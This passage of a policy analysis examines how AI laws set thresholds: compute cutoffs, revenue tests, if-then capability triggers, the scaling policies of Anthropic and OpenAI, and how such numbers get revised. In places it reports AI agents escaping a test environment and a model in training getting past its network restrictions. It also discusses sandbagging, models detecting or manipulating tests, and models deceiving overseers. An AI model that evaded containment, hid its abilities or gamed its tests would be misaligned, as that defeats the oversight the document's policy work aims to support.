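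Newsom addressed this other gap in September 2026, when he asked state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Lowering the compute cutoff alone would bring more models under the law, but their developers would still not have to report most escapes.

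### How many models will pass 10²⁶

While McCandlish worries about models below the cutoff, others expect too many models to exceed it. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

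Companies disclose too little for anyone to check the projection against a complete count of models above 10²⁶. But the projection depends on developers continuing to use more compute for each model, and the accounts of GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models show that some did not. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute. The number of models above the threshold could still grow quickly, but a few years later than projected.

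The two complaints are compatible. By 2030 the cutoff might catch 200 models, many of them ordinary, and still miss a dangerous one trained efficiently or distilled from a larger model. Raising the cutoff would miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would catch more ordinary ones. Chips are making it cheaper to exceed T while better methods reduce C, so no fixed figure can deal with both trends.

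How much each error matters depends on what the law requires. Covering a harmless model does little harm if the developer only has to publish a few pages about it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi (2026) adds in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, so it has value even if the present risk turns out to be small. A legislator could reasonably set a low cutoff for transparency duties and a much higher one for requiring a licence.

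### What the alternatives have to predict

Anthropic now recommends a lower compute cutoff together with tests of company size. Its June framework for federal law (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish thinks the lower cutoff may affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though outsiders cannot verify the comparison. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the tenfold reduction in the cutoff offsets about two years of that decline.

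Revenue and spending are easier for outsiders to check than compute, because companies already keep accounts, and a company cannot leave the law's scope by training more efficiently. These thresholds apply to a developer rather than a single model, which makes it natural to cover practices that affect all its models, such as security and internal use. But a legislator who chooses this method has to predict which organisations will build dangerous systems.

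That prediction seems fairly safe for the most expensive general-purpose models over the next year or two. It is unreliable for biological design tools, many of which come from universities and research institutes with no AI revenue. It also fails for a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, though Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover such a company. California's test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could pass $500 million in January and not face the heavier duties until the following January.

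Some bills set thresholds only in dollars. Michigan's HB 4668 would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would just have met the $5 million threshold, but a developer that needed half as much chip time for a similar model a year later would not. Whether a spending threshold covers a model therefore still depends on chip prices and training efficiency.

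A definition based on capability would be closer to what legislators care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop one and update it regularly. Legislators would then have to predict that tests will reveal dangerous abilities in time. A developer also couldn't learn whether the law applied until it had built at least part of the model.

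The EU's underlying definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models of the day, not a fixed standard. This keeps the law focused on a small group of models, as the Center for Data Innovation wants. But a model that was at the frontier in 2026 may no longer count in 2028, even though it will be just as able to help an attacker. A relative definition therefore relies on society's defences improving quickly enough to make former frontier models safe.

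*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that legislators consider a model's capabilities and its effects, such as the number of commercial users, as well as its compute, and that they keep the thresholds open to updating, according to Mondaq's summary, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. If a law covers any model that meets one of these thresholds, it depends less on a single forecast, because a model below the compute threshold might still exceed the one for users. Such a law is also broader and less predictable.

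Finally, a legislature can name the goal and leave an agency to define the thresholds. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law largely takes this approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies how federal law would override state laws in much more detail than it defines thresholds, so policymakers would have to write most of the definitions. Delegation spares legislators from predicting compute or revenue, but they have to predict that the agency will have competent staff, access to the companies' figures and the will to act.

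| Basis of the rule | What the legislator has to predict |
|---|---|
| Training compute | How much compute a dangerous model will need |
| Training cost | The same, and the price of compute |
| Revenue or research spending | Which organisations will build dangerous models |
| Capability tests | Whether the tests will detect danger in time |
| Agency definition | Whether the agency will be able and willing to act |

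### How numbers get revised

Every fixed number is likely to become wrong, so it matters how easy it is to change. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ cutoff through a delegated act, a legal change it makes under powers granted by the legislature. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. The European Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If the Commission decides to use this power, the process is far quicker than passing the Act itself, which took three years.

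Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Changes to the lists can follow fairly quickly, but changing the Act's basic structure would need new legislation. If METR's four-month doubling time held, the length of task AI can complete would double 12 times between full reviews, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. A four-year interval is reasonable only if progress is much slower.

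California reviews its definitions more often but gives the reviewer less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. Any change then requires the legislature to pass a bill. Because most new California laws take effect on the following 1 January, a change recommended in the first report would normally apply from 2028.

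The law also sets criteria for the department's definitions, and these conflict. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law applies. A compute threshold is simple and gives developers advance notice, but it is hard to verify as long as companies keep their compute figures secret. Revenue is easier to verify. Capability is the measure closest to the danger, but the criteria count against it because tests can give no firm answer before training.

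Earlier drafts gave officials more authority. SB 53 once allowed the Attorney General to change by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly report. In 2024 a committee proposed letting a new state body update SB 1047's definition of a covered model from 2027, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes. A later version of the bill had the Government Operations Agency set the compute figures instead, and kept the original definition in force until the agency adopted a new one.

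An expiry clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so they cannot simply ignore an unwelcome review. But if the legislature is deadlocked, a useful law could lapse along with its outdated threshold. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting only the threshold expire. For example, they could provide that a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations will fall to 10²⁵ after two years unless they vote for another figure.

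Under that design, the law becomes stricter if no one acts. This makes sense if a legislator worries more about efficient training, but not if they expect hundreds of harmless models to exceed the threshold. Choosing two years also requires a guess about how soon the old figure will stop working.

### Dates are forecasts too

When legislators set a starting date, they predict when companies and regulators will be ready, and how long the public can wait. The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI show how such predictions can go wrong. Under the original Act, the duties for uses such as hiring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. Companies would be able to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies fell behind in writing them.

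In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply once the standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. This would have replaced a forecast of when the support would be ready with a condition that it be ready. The amending law instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

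The original dates may still have been reasonable despite the delay. A deadline can push standards bodies to work faster, and companies prefer a known date to one that depends on a committee. But the postponement put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, and may have led others to expect another one. When legislators move a date at the last moment, the public gets less protection than the statute promised, and companies have less certainty than if the statute had openly tied the date to a condition.

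### Who should be able to change the number

Making a threshold easier to revise gives more power to whoever revises it. Moving the cutoff from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations changes which companies bear the cost of the law and how much risk everyone else accepts, even if it may look like a technical correction. Critics of delegation argue that elected legislators should make such choices. Their objection applies even more strongly to standards bodies, private associations where companies can afford to send more experts than consumer groups can.

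The licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would apply only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending, so it would not affect most developers of open models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi describes an early analysis that still called the bill awful because "the regulator could move the thresholds". He replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that no official will ever restrict an open model. He is right that some discretion is unavoidable, but a future government could use the power to move thresholds against companies it disliked. A legislature can limit that power in advance.

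Paul Ohm, an American law professor, made a more general case for specific laws in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He argued that a law that names a technology works rather like an expiry clause, because it stops fitting as the technology changes and the legislature then has to revisit it. If the law is neutral, officials can extend old powers to new technologies without public debate. On this view, legislators benefit when a compute cutoff goes out of date, because they have to return to the question with better evidence.

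The weakness in this argument is that legislators may not return to update the law. A 1986 American law gave email stored for more than 180 days less protection than newer email, at a time when few people left messages on a server that long. Storage soon became cheap enough for people to keep email much longer, and the 180-day limit stopped making sense. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to remove the distinction, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

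Ohm's argument also works better for surveillance than for AI safety. When a specific surveillance law fails to cover a new technology, the police may lack a power they want and have every reason to ask the legislature for it. When a compute threshold misses a dangerous model, the developer benefits and the people at risk may not know about the gap. Companies will complain at once, however, if the threshold catches too many harmless models. Fixed thresholds are therefore more likely to be raised than lowered. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is an exception, but the public cannot count on companies to make such requests.

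Delegation can also fail through inaction. Zvi points out that the FRONTIER Act would leave enforcement to a single official in the Commerce Department and permanently stop the states from acting, so nobody else could enforce the law if that official had no interest in doing so. An agency may also depend on the regulated companies for the compute figures it needs.

Legislators can keep some control over a compute threshold without fixing a single figure for years. They could let an agency set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, require it to publish its reasons, and, as the EU does, give themselves three months to overrule it. Anthropic's framework recommends procedural, judicial and structural limits on the agency's discretion for similar reasons. The range would still reflect a forecast, but officials could correct moderate errors within months, and anyone who wanted a figure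 outside the range would have to persuade the legislature.

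## Rules triggered by measured capabilities

A conditional rule, or if-then commitment, can refer directly to a model's dangerous abilities instead of using compute as a proxy. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, its developer must take specified precautions. Until then, the rule requires little beyond testing, so someone who doubts that dangerous models will ever appear can support the same rule as someone who expects them next year.

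Transformer credits the idea to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and Holden Karnofsky, among others. Karnofsky helped develop it in 2023 and explained it in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The US National Academies have since proposed something similar for biological tools.

### From a harm to a response

The rule-maker starts by naming a harm and the capability that would enable it. In Karnofsky's example, the harm is a catastrophic attack with a chemical or biological weapon, and the capability is giving advice good enough to give an attacker a substantial chance of success, which he suggests could mean more than 10%. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model that could help a trained virologist but not this person would therefore not trigger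 the rule.

The ideal test would give such people the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody could allow that, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Participants could attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. A human expert could play the part of the AI over a chat service to show where novices most need help, and developers could turn the conversations into quick automated tests. The simplest substitute is to ask the model questions about biology.

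Most tests in use when he wrote were of this last kind, and they are much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. A model that does badly on them probably cannot give that guidance, but a model that does well may not be able to either, because the task requires more than knowing the answers.

The rule-maker then sets the trigger, which should be some way below the dangerous level. This leaves a margin in case testers have failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, and gives the developer time to prepare.

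Finally, the rule specifies what the developer must do in response. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attacker from getting the advice, and must store the weights so that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development as the model approaches the trigger. Karnofsky also sees a case for forbidding the open release of such a model, but he does not settle the question because open models have large benefits.

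### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by 2024. The table summarises the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI began to rewrite in August 2026. The descriptions of OpenAI's two levels come from the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

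| Threshold | What the model could do | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft of the weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers |
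| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, monitoring of internal AI development, published risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |

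Anthropic sets separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons because they involve different attackers. The non-novel threshold concerns the large number of people who currently lack the skill to make a weapon. The novel threshold concerns a few capable teams that have millions of dollars and recent PhDs but lack a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A trial with novices would be informative about the first threshold but nearly useless for the second.

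In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or turn out stricter than the threshold required. It now expects developers to make a "strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. OpenAI has a similar difficulty. Its leaders decide whether safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal group. The blogger ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company never specified how sure it had to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

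### What a conditional rule still has to predict

A conditional rule covers only the harms that someone identified in advance. OpenAI sets thresholds for risks it can test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it puts poorly understood risks, including a model copying itself without permission and bypassing safety mechanisms, in separate "research categories". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, resembled these poorly understood risks at least as much as it did the cyber risks for which OpenAI had thresholds.

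Karnofsky accepts that today's commitments may turn out to address the wrong risks. But he argues that many threats call for the same precautions, such as strong security for model weights, so preparing for one harm may help with others. This is plausible for harms that begin with theft or misuse, but less so for harms that accumulate through many small incidents, which he thinks suit a different kind of rule.

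The rule-maker also has to predict that the test results will reflect the actual danger. A trigger tied to the written virology test described earlier would have taken effect in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched the experts, but one tied to the laboratory trial with novices would not have taken effect.

Even a perfect test leaves a forecast about speed, because capability keeps growing during the lead time, the months between the trigger and the moment the response works. Suppose capability doubles every T months and the lead time is L months. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the response is ready. For the response to be ready when capability reaches a dangerous level D, the trigger multiplied by this factor must equal D:

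trigger = D × 2^(−L/T)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Nobody has shown that this, or any other time horizon, is the dangerous level. The table uses METR's doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days.

| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 12 months | Trigger if it takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 hours | 30 hours |
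| 4 months | 5 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 2.3 hours | 20 hours |

If the response takes 12 months, a legislator who gets the doubling time wrong can set the trigger much too late or too early. If she sets it at 12 hours but capability doubles every four months, AI will reach the dangerous level about seven months after the trigger, and the response will be five months late. If she sets it at 2.3 hours and capability doubles every seven months, the precautions will be in place almost 17 months before anyone needs them. If the response takes three months, the trigger lies between 20 and 30 hours whichever doubling time is right, so shortening the response can make up for a poor forecast.

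The lead time must also include any delay in noticing that a model has passed the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its thorough assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap had forced its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. If a model can pass the trigger six months before anyone notices, and the response takes another 12 months, the lead time is 18 months. At a four-month doubling time, that lowers the trigger from 5 hours to 1.8 hours.

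Measurement error complicates this further. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so a regulator with a 12-hour trigger could not have told whether the model was well below the trigger or already past the dangerous level of 40 hours.

Anthropic's first policy called for a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently developers use it. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example from Anthropic's current policy, the buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast (81-fold growth a year), it lasts about five. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It replaced the figure with a general duty to estimate how further development would affect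 the results.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It called this treatment a precaution in the model's system card. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

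Those seven months were roughly the time OpenAI had to prepare between its two cyber thresholds. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator on the 2025 framework said the Critical level for cyber sounded "extremely high", but a model reached it within a year and a half. OpenAI was still preparing when it got the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated to 2023, and that the company was rewriting it as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds.

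OpenAI did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and tighten the isolation of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical.

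Releasing a Critical model did not by itself break the 2025 framework, which requires sufficient safeguards but sets no fixed delay. OpenAI's original 2023 version, as Karnofsky quotes it, was stricter in one respect, because it let the company keep developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below after accounting for safeguards. OpenAI replaced this fairly definite limit with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, well before any model came close to the limit. The new wording may be more sensible, since a dangerous capability need not cause harm if the safeguards work, but outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the company has kept its commitment.

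The tests were also only part of the reason for OpenAI's stronger safeguards, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September a model in training got past the restrictions on its network access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The pause followed an incident rather than a test score. Incidents are harder to dispute than scores, but a rule triggered only by incidents gives no time to prepare for the first one.

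By November OpenAI had added further checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Frequent reviews shorten the time a problem can go unnoticed, though OpenAI still decides whether a model passes.

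### When tests stop giving an answer

Both companies now apply safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, a weaker standard than requiring that the model has been shown to reach it. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. Explaining the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it applied the safeguards as a precaution when some models had clearly approached its thresholds without definitely passing them.

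Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. As explained earlier, passing easy tests does not show that the risk is high either. Harder tests take longer, and when Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. If a trial takes a year and capability doubles every four months, the newest models at the end will be eight times as capable, by that measure, as the ones in the trial.

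The automated research threshold has been difficult for a different reason. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice, in April and July. One criterion in the current version is whether AI research is plausibly responsible for progress at double the normal rate. METR's investigation at Anthropic produced a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which does not settle whether the criterion is met, both because the range extends above and below double and because METR and the policy use different baselines.

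Tests may also become less reliable because models detect them. A model that detects that it is being tested could perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in use. Anthropic cautions in its July 2026 policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI lists sandbagging among its research categories, so it considers the risk real but does not yet have adequate tests for it. This problem is worse than ordinary measurement error because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it can do.

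When tests are inconclusive, acting on suspicion is reasonable if the response places little burden on the developer. Anthropic says it implemented its third level of safeguards at a reasonable cost to the company. When it could not confidently rule out that a model could automate research, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which was even less of a burden. Legislators should expect developers to be much less willing to stop training a leading model over an inconclusive test.

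Uncertainty about where the danger lies also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which groups contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players do not know how much they must contribute, cooperation collapses, even among people who want the cooperative outcome. He argues that AI developers are in a similar position, since each doubts that the others will act at the same point.

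### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge.

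The policy now requires a delay in narrower circumstances. One is when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. The company may also pause in other circumstances.

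Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME and questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone, citing a RAND report that security against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations is "currently not possible". Anthropic had also expected governments to act as capabilities grew, but they mostly did not.

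In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that developers' safety promises are worthless, and others asked why any company should make a commitment if Anthropic could not keep one.

Anthropic's argument about competition is sound, but competition was not a surprise. Karnofsky discussed it in 2024 and suggested that early commitments include an "escape clause" that applies when a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI added something similar in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A company misleads nobody by announcing an escape clause at the start, but Anthropic made an unconditional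 pledge, gained whatever trust came with it, and added the conditions later. In its defence, it added them before any model had forced it to pause, and it explained the change openly.

The new conditions also require forecasts. To know whether it has a significant lead, Anthropic must predict what its competitors will soon build, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. If every developer promised to be as careful as its rivals, they might all be careful, or they might all wait for someone else to start.

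OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 suggest that a leading company can stop for a couple of weeks without losing its position. They provide little evidence about an open-ended pause, which Anthropic's original pledge might have required.

Companies may also decide that a trigger is too strict once their models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a pledge written in 2020 to halt AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done this, or nearly so, and that companies should honour the pledge they would have made. Such a trigger may have been set too low, since models have met it without a catastrophe. Anthropic decided in 2024 that its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own was too low, and downgraded it to a prompt for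 further testing. Each such revision can be justified, but a trigger will not constrain a company that revises it whenever a model comes near. Mengesha thinks companies have a lasting reason to prefer flexible rules, because a codified trigger limits their managers' discretion under competitive pressure.

### Writing triggers into law

A law could fix some of this. It would bind competitors in the same jurisdiction equally, which would weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, and a company could not rewrite it alone. Karnofsky always expected regulation to take over from voluntary commitments. In September 2024 he thought the practices might be ready for formal standards in about two years, and that policymakers could then base regulation on commitments that had proved practical. The two years have passed, and Anthropic still states in its July 2026 policy that nobody can specify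 in much detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

California's SB 53 takes a smaller step. It requires large developers to publish a risk-management plan, or framework, that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Orrick. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers' summaries of risk assessments must cover the results and the role of outside organisations. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty.

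This makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore its own trigger. However, the law does not set the trigger or specify what must happen when a model reaches it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), companies can fill in the law's requirements as they establish best practices. A developer could therefore comply with the law even if its framework has a high threshold and a mild response. Ziosi defends the approach as a way to use companies' expertise while government bodies verify their claims, but adds that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

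The penalty is also small. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), only the Attorney General can sue for it, and it cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework it publishes to satisfy laws such as SB 53, so the Attorney General may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

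A stronger law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, the rule would seldom take effect, because ambiguous results are now common in biology. Requiring the developer to prove that its model was safe would bring most frontier models under the rule, including some harmless ones. Legislators would have to choose between these errors by judging how likely the danger is and how burdensome the precautions would be. They could make either error less serious by imposing lighter requirements, such as better security, when results are unclear and halting training only on stronger evidence.

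Legal triggers would also give developers a reason to test their models less thoroughly. It takes effort to get a model's best performance in a test, and in 2024 Anthropic found that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small. A company facing a costly legal duty would have more reason to leave such gaps, so the law would need testers who do not work for the developer.

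Some problems would remain even with good testers. A California or US law cannot bind a developer in China, and a rule that allows development to continue until a trigger is met relies on everyone being able to stop there. In *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, a LessWrong discussion of an international treaty on this model, a critic describes the plan as racing to the brink and hoping to stop. Under the lead-time formula, meeting that objection requires a trigger set far enough below the dangerous level and a quick response once it is met.

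Mengesha suggests that developers could make their promises more credible by filing their if-then plans in his proposed public registry, along with a bond they would forfeit if a trigger was met and they failed to act. The bond would have to exceed what a developer could gain by carrying on, which for a leading company is likely to be far more than SB 53's $1 million.

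## Preparing to regulate without committing to a forecast

A trigger is useful only if the government has people who can interpret the test results and the authority to act on them. Some writers therefore want governments to build that capacity first and postpone most decisions about what to restrict. The fullest version of this strategy is radical optionality, which Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed in April 2026.

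### The case for radical optionality

The argument has four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will appear within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
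4. Governments take years to build the institutions that could provide it, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption is a reason not to write detailed rules yet, but the fourth is a reason to start preparing now. Winter and Bullock admit that their strategy also involves prediction, since they expect that transformative AI may arrive and that it would have military uses. These forecasts are modest, because the first assumption requires only that transformative AI be possible within a decade, and the fourth is about governments rather than AI. The EU's standards bodies fell behind on the AI Act, which is some evidence for the fourth assumption.

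Winter and Bullock mostly recommend measures that give officials more information. Reporting duties would require developers to tell an agency about their safety tests and security. A rule proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Confidential reports can include trade secrets that a company could not safely publish, so Winter and Bullock want them in addition to public transparency duties, with independent audits added later.

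Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing those risks. A federal law could protect anyone at a frontier developer who reports a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

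For evaluation, Congress would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in statute and fund it properly. For security, the government would write voluntary standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Security matters because the government can no longer decide how people use a model if a foreign state steals its weights. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure, and want governments to recruit more experts than their current work requires. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists that officials could call on in an emergency.

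These measures leave open whether a developer may publish a biological design tool, but they allow the legislator to make that decision with better information and the government to act on it faster.

### Option value

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The invented loss table from the section on forecast independence shows how to calculate it. The loss from open release is 0 if the tools stay harmless and 100 if they become dangerous. In the same two cases, the losses are 2 and 25 for managed access, and 12 and 15 for a ban. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected losses are 20 for open release, 6.6 for managed access and 12.6 for a ban, so managed access is the best choice.

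A legislator who knew the future would choose open release if the tools were going to stay harmless and a ban if they were not. The expected loss would be 20% of 15, or 3. Perfect foreknowledge would therefore reduce the expected loss from 6.6 to 3, so a legislator should pay at most 3.6 in total for research, testing or reporting that serves only to inform this decision.

That limit is 0.85 if the chance of danger is 1%, 3.6 if it is 20% and 6 if it is 50%. It falls to zero when danger is certain, because there is nothing left to learn. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% and a worried legislator who puts it at 50% could agree that some spending on information is worthwhile and still propose budgets that differ sevenfold.

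In practice information may come too late. Suppose the government allows open release until it gets a warning, then imposes a ban. Let d be the chance that, if the tools are going to become dangerous, the warning comes and the government acts before anyone publishes a dangerous one. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss is:

0.2 × (15d + 100(1 − d)) = 20 − 17d

This is lower than the 6.6 from managed access only if d is above about 79%. That is hard to achieve because officials have to notice the danger and the government has to respond. If officials notice 90% of dangers in time and the government acts promptly on 80% of their warnings, d is only 72%.

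The government could instead start with managed access, then switch to open release or a ban once it learns which future it is in. If the probability of learning this in time is d in both futures, the expected loss is 6.6 − 3.6d.

| Chance of learning in time | Open release until warned | Managed access throughout | Managed access, then revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
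| 80% | 6.4 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |

If the chance of danger is above about 2.6%, starting with managed access is better unless the government is certain to learn in time. This is the same threshold at which managed access became better than open release in the original example. Nobody can recall published weights, so keeping options open may require some restriction now. That partly conflicts with Winter and Bullock's advice to hold back from regulating, but a legislator could still follow most of their advice by restricting only irreversible releases.

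Better warning helps a permissive government most. Raising d by ten percentage points saves 1.7 if the government starts with open release, but only 0.36 if it starts with managed access. So opponents of early regulation have a stronger reason than its supporters to pay for testing and expert staff.

### Whether the measures suit every future

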